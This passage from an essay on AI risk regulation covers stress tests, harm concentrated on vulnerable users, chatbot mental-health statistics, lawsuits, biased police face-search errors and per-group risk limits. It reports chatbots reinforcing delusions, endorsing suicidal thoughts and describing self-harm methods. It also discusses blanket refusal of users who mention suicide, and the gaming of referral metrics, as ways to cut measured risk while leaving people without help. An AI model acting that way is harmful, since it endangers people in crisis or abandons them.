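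Stress tests look ahead instead. Banking regulators invent a severe recession, estimate how much each bank would lose, and check whether it would have enough capital left. One equivalent for AI might check whether hospitals could treat patients if their main model stopped working for a week. Another might run thousands of agents on a booking system before it opens to the public. Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios are a small version of the second test, with at most 52 agents. Running 74 of these scenarios once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so tests on a realistic scale would be expensive.

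A stress test also needs a measure of success. For banks, that measure is capital, but regulators would have to choose a different one for each use of AI. A test covers only the dangers its designers think of. In 2022 the Federal Reserve tested large American banks against a recession with very low interest rates. The following March, Silicon Valley Bank, which was not in that year's test, collapsed after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds. Stress tests are least useful for slow changes, such as firms training fewer beginners, because they may never cause a sudden crisis that a test could simulate.

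## AI harms concentrated on vulnerable people

When juries stop trusting recordings, almost everyone loses a little protection. Other AI harms may fall mainly on a small number of people, and an average over all users understates the danger to them.

A hypothetical chatbot with 1 billion users adds an average of 1 in 10 million to their yearly risk of death. That is a tenth of HSE's negligible-risk cutoff, but it still means 100 deaths a year. If all 100 deaths occur among 1 million especially vulnerable users, each of them has an added yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public, and the other 999 million have no added risk.

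A group's risk depends on how its share of the deaths compares with its share of the users:

group's risk = average risk × (share of deaths ÷ share of users)

The vulnerable users are 0.1% of users but account for all of the deaths, so their risk is 1,000 times the average. If they accounted for only half of the deaths, their risk would be 500 times the average, or 1 in 20,000.

### Exposure, sensitivity and disadvantage

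Regulators of chemicals and radiation have several ways to avoid relying on averages. One is to calculate the risk to the most exposed person, as EPA does for air pollution. Radiation regulators use a less extreme case, the "representative person", whose dose is typical of the more highly exposed members of the public. ICRP advises that a regulator who has estimated the whole range of doses should choose this person so that no more than about 5% of people receive a higher dose.

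These methods deal mainly with people who are more exposed. Some people are also more sensitive, so the same exposure does them more harm. A 1996 law requires EPA to divide by an extra factor of ten when it sets a safe dose for a pesticide, to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. Suppose a pesticide has no visible effect on rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. EPA would usually divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because people differ in sensitivity, which gives 0.1 milligrams. The extra factor lowers this to 0.01 milligrams.

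For carcinogens that damage DNA, EPA's 2005 guidance adjusts the risk by age. Unless the agency has better data on the chemical, it multiplies the risk from exposure before age 2 by ten, and from exposure between 2 and 16 by three. For someone who takes in the same dose every year for 70 years, the estimated risk rises by about two-thirds:

(2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54 × 1) ÷ 70 ≈ 1.66

Regulators can also protect particular places. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for schools, hospitals and prisons. Hospital patients may be more sensitive to toxic smoke than healthy adults, and prisoners can't escape it even if they are no more sensitive.

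Existing disadvantage is a reason to protect people even when they face no more added risk than others. Suppose a factory adds one in a million to the yearly risk of death for everyone in two towns, and people in one town already die younger because of poverty and poor medical care. A limit on added risk treats the towns alike. A regulator could still give the poorer town more protection, but would have to defend this as fair rather than as a response to a larger added risk.

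Chatbot users can be vulnerable because of their exposure, sensitivity or disadvantage. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day is more exposed. Someone developing psychosis may be more sensitive, because agreement that would merely flatter another user could strengthen a delusion. Someone who can't afford a therapist is at a disadvantage, and may have nowhere else to turn if the chatbot gives bad advice. A limit based on the heaviest users would protect the first person but could miss someone who asks for help once, during a crisis.

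### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. The last column of the table applies the October 2025 percentages to that number, so its figures are calculated rather than counted.

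| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. OpenAI also warns that it has to tolerate some false alarms from its detection system to catch enough real cases. Suppose 1,000 of every 1 million users are planning suicide, and the system flags 800 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,799 people, more than half of them by mistake, and the company would report a rate of 0.18% when the true rate was 0.1%.

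Even a perfect count of suicidal users would not show how many ChatGPT had harmed, because someone who was already suicidal is part of the 0.15% whether the conversation helped them, hurt them or made no difference. Similarly, most callers to a suicide helpline are in distress, but that does not show that helplines cause harm.

About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users are typical, about 81,000 of them would die this way each year without any effect from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 810 deaths a year. A 1% increase would add only 0.9 in a million to the average user's annual risk, just under HSE's cutoff. But suppose 5% of users seriously consider suicide in a year. If all 810 additional deaths were among them, their added risk would be 18 in a million.

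OpenAI also tested ChatGPT on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and scored an updated GPT-5 as following the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77%. The company picked hard cases, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It is also not a rate of harm, since users may be unharmed by a poor reply or not helped by a correct one.

### What patients and users report

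Since then, researchers have collected more direct evidence of harm. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a search of Danish psychiatric records found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. According to PsyPost, the records covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, so the 38 were about 1 patient in 1,400. The true number could be higher, because the search found only cases where staff had written "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or a misspelling of them. It could be lower, because some of the 38 might have become worse anyway.

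*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. Four reports mentioned a death by suicide. Only 32.4% mentioned a previous mental illness, while 44.9% suggested that a new one had begun, so a safeguard that covered only people with a diagnosis might miss many of those at risk. ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of the reports, but this is not evidence that it is worse than its rivals, because it receives about 60–75% of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms, according to figures in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

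Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large American medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. These patients may be especially sensitive to chatbots, but the figure is evidence of this only if they made up less than 61% of the centre's psychosis patients who used chatbots.

For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more dependence on AI and more harmful experiences. The researchers also asked whether a chatbot had ever treated harmful behaviour as normal, discouraged the person from talking to others or reinforced a baseless belief. Among people without active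 suicidal thoughts, 44.1% said yes, compared with 66.7% of those with such thoughts and 90.5% of those who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

People who used AI more often were no more likely to report such behaviour, which suggests that exposure alone does not explain the difference. But the survey can't show whether chatbots made people's distress worse or people in greater distress had different conversations with them. It also included no one who had avoided AI.

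*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. Yet in the survey, people whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were not detectably more likely to contact a professional. People whose chatbot had suggested a friend or relative had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. If this reflects cause and effect, a developer could improve its chatbot's score on referrals, a common measure of safety, without making many people safer.

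### Measuring deaths caused and lives saved

To measure how much risk a chatbot adds, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without it, preferably by assigning them at random. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind, in which 185 adults received a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. A trial that small might detect a change in depression or anxiety, but not in deaths.

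Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in a high-risk group die by suicide each year, and a chatbot raises this to 1.1 in 1,000. The added risk is 1 in 10,000, the most HSE would tolerate. Researchers would need about 1.6 million people with the chatbot and another 1.6 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if they counted hospital treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide, but they would then have to estimate the increase in deaths from the increase in self-harm.

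It would be unethical to study harm by giving suicidal people a chatbot in the expectation that it would hurt them. A developer could instead choose at random which users receive a new safeguard first and compare the groups before everyone gets it. An independent body would have to link the results to medical and death records, since few people would want a chatbot company to hold those records.

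Even a very large trial would measure only the net effect. If a chatbot saved 500 people and led 300 others to their deaths, the trial would show 200 fewer deaths. On Frick's view, the developer could justify this to every user if each had a better chance of being saved than of being harmed. But if most of the 300 had psychosis and most of the 500 did not, people with psychosis could object that the chatbot had made their prospects worse. Researchers would therefore have to report results for this group separately.

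### Lawsuits and crisis rules

Courts will have to decide some of these cases without such evidence. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, including one about a 15-year-old boy who died in April (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so exempt from the stricter standards of product liability law. It has also asked people to reserve judgement, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

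Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. A state could prove that without showing how much ChatGPT adds to anyone's risk of death. The number of lawsuits doesn't measure that risk either, because some bereaved families never see the conversations or find a lawyer, and an allegation may be wrong.

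Lawmakers have focused on procedures. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators in California must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures will be another measure of prevalence, like OpenAI's percentages. An operator could report more referrals because its users are in more danger or because its detection has improved.

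### False matches in police face searches

A system can also endanger one group more than others by making more mistakes about people in that group. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes large-scale discrimination among the harms that AI thresholds should prevent. Even someone who thinks discrimination violates rights at any error rate needs to know whom the errors affect.

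Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that police used to compare suspects' photographs with custody images. The results, which became public in December 2025, include the chance that a search for someone not in the database returns a false match.

| Person in the photograph | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0%, or 1 in 25 |
| Black man | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
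| Black woman | 9.9%, or about 1 in 10 |

Suppose police run 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database: 9,000 for white people, 500 for Asian people, 250 for Black men and 250 for Black women. They would get about 49 false matches, an average rate of 0.5%, which might look acceptable. About 25 of those would come from the searches for Black women, which make up 2.5% of all searches.

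An officer is supposed to check a match before making an arrest, so a false match need not lead to one. A person's yearly risk of wrongful arrest depends on how often police search for people who look like her, how often the software is wrong about them and how readily officers believe it. If police searched for Black women twice as often as for other people, that would double a risk already multiplied by the software's higher error rate for them.

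After an early warning about bias in the face-search software, police chiefs raised the minimum score for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. They soon reversed the change because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office later said it had bought new software with no statistically significant bias, so the problem was probably a fault in the earlier product rather than an unavoidable result of searching for faces.

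A system with equal error rates across groups can still produce unequal results. For example, medical software might detect 90% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy people in every group. In a group where 10% of people have cancer, 67% of those flagged have the disease. In a group where 1% have cancer, only 15% of those flagged do, and the rest may undergo biopsies they don't need. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect system generally can't equalise both the error rates and the share of positive results that are correct, so a regulator has to decide which difference to limit.

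### A separate limit for each group

A regulator could apply a limit to each group as well as to the average. The hypothetical chatbot that causes 100 deaths would then exceed a one-in-a-million limit 100 times over. But the groups have to be ones that people can recognise in advance, such as teenagers or people with a history of psychosis. Otherwise, the population could be divided so finely that the 100 people who will die form a group with a risk of 100%, and no activity that kills anyone could pass.

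Estimates for small groups are uncertain because they rest on little data. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million for a group requires 3 million conversations from that group. If the group makes up 0.1% of users, a random sample would need about 3 billion conversations to include that many. The survey's figure of 90.5% for recent inpatients comes from 19 people out of 21, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%.

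Groups also overlap. The police software's false match rate of 5.5% for Black people as a whole conceals the difference between men and women. But if a regulator combined two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and whether someone is disabled, it would have 120 groups to check. It would need about 360,000 trials to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every group. If the test wrongly failed 5% of groups that met the limit, about six of the 120 would fail even if all of them met it.

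To check whether it meets a risk limit for people in crisis, a developer must also identify which users those are. In the survey, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that if she went into hospital, nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. If users like her learn that a chatbot is assessing them and may alert someone, they may stop telling it the truth.

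The easiest way to meet a risk limit for a group is to exclude the group. The American battery maker Johnson Controls once barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could prove they were infertile, because lead can harm a foetus. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that this was illegal sex discrimination. A chatbot company could similarly block anyone who mentions suicide. Its own figures would improve, but some of the people it turned away would have nobody else to talk to. In the survey, 16.3% used AI as their only support, and 70% of them had thought about suicide in the past year.

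Pesticide law protects children without requiring shopkeepers to identify them or refuse to serve them, because EPA lowers the permitted residue in everyone's food. A regulator could likewise require a chatbot's ordinary behaviour to be safe for a user in crisis, and demand a tenfold safety margin where nobody has tested the chatbot on vulnerable people. Adults who are in no danger would then get more cautious answers than they need.

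Caution can also harm the people it is meant to protect. When the survey asked what a chatbot should do if someone discloses suicidal thoughts, 21.8% of respondents ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last. People with more signs of suicide risk were less inclined to want crisis resources or a handover to a human. If a chatbot always handed them over, some might leave the conversation before anyone could help.
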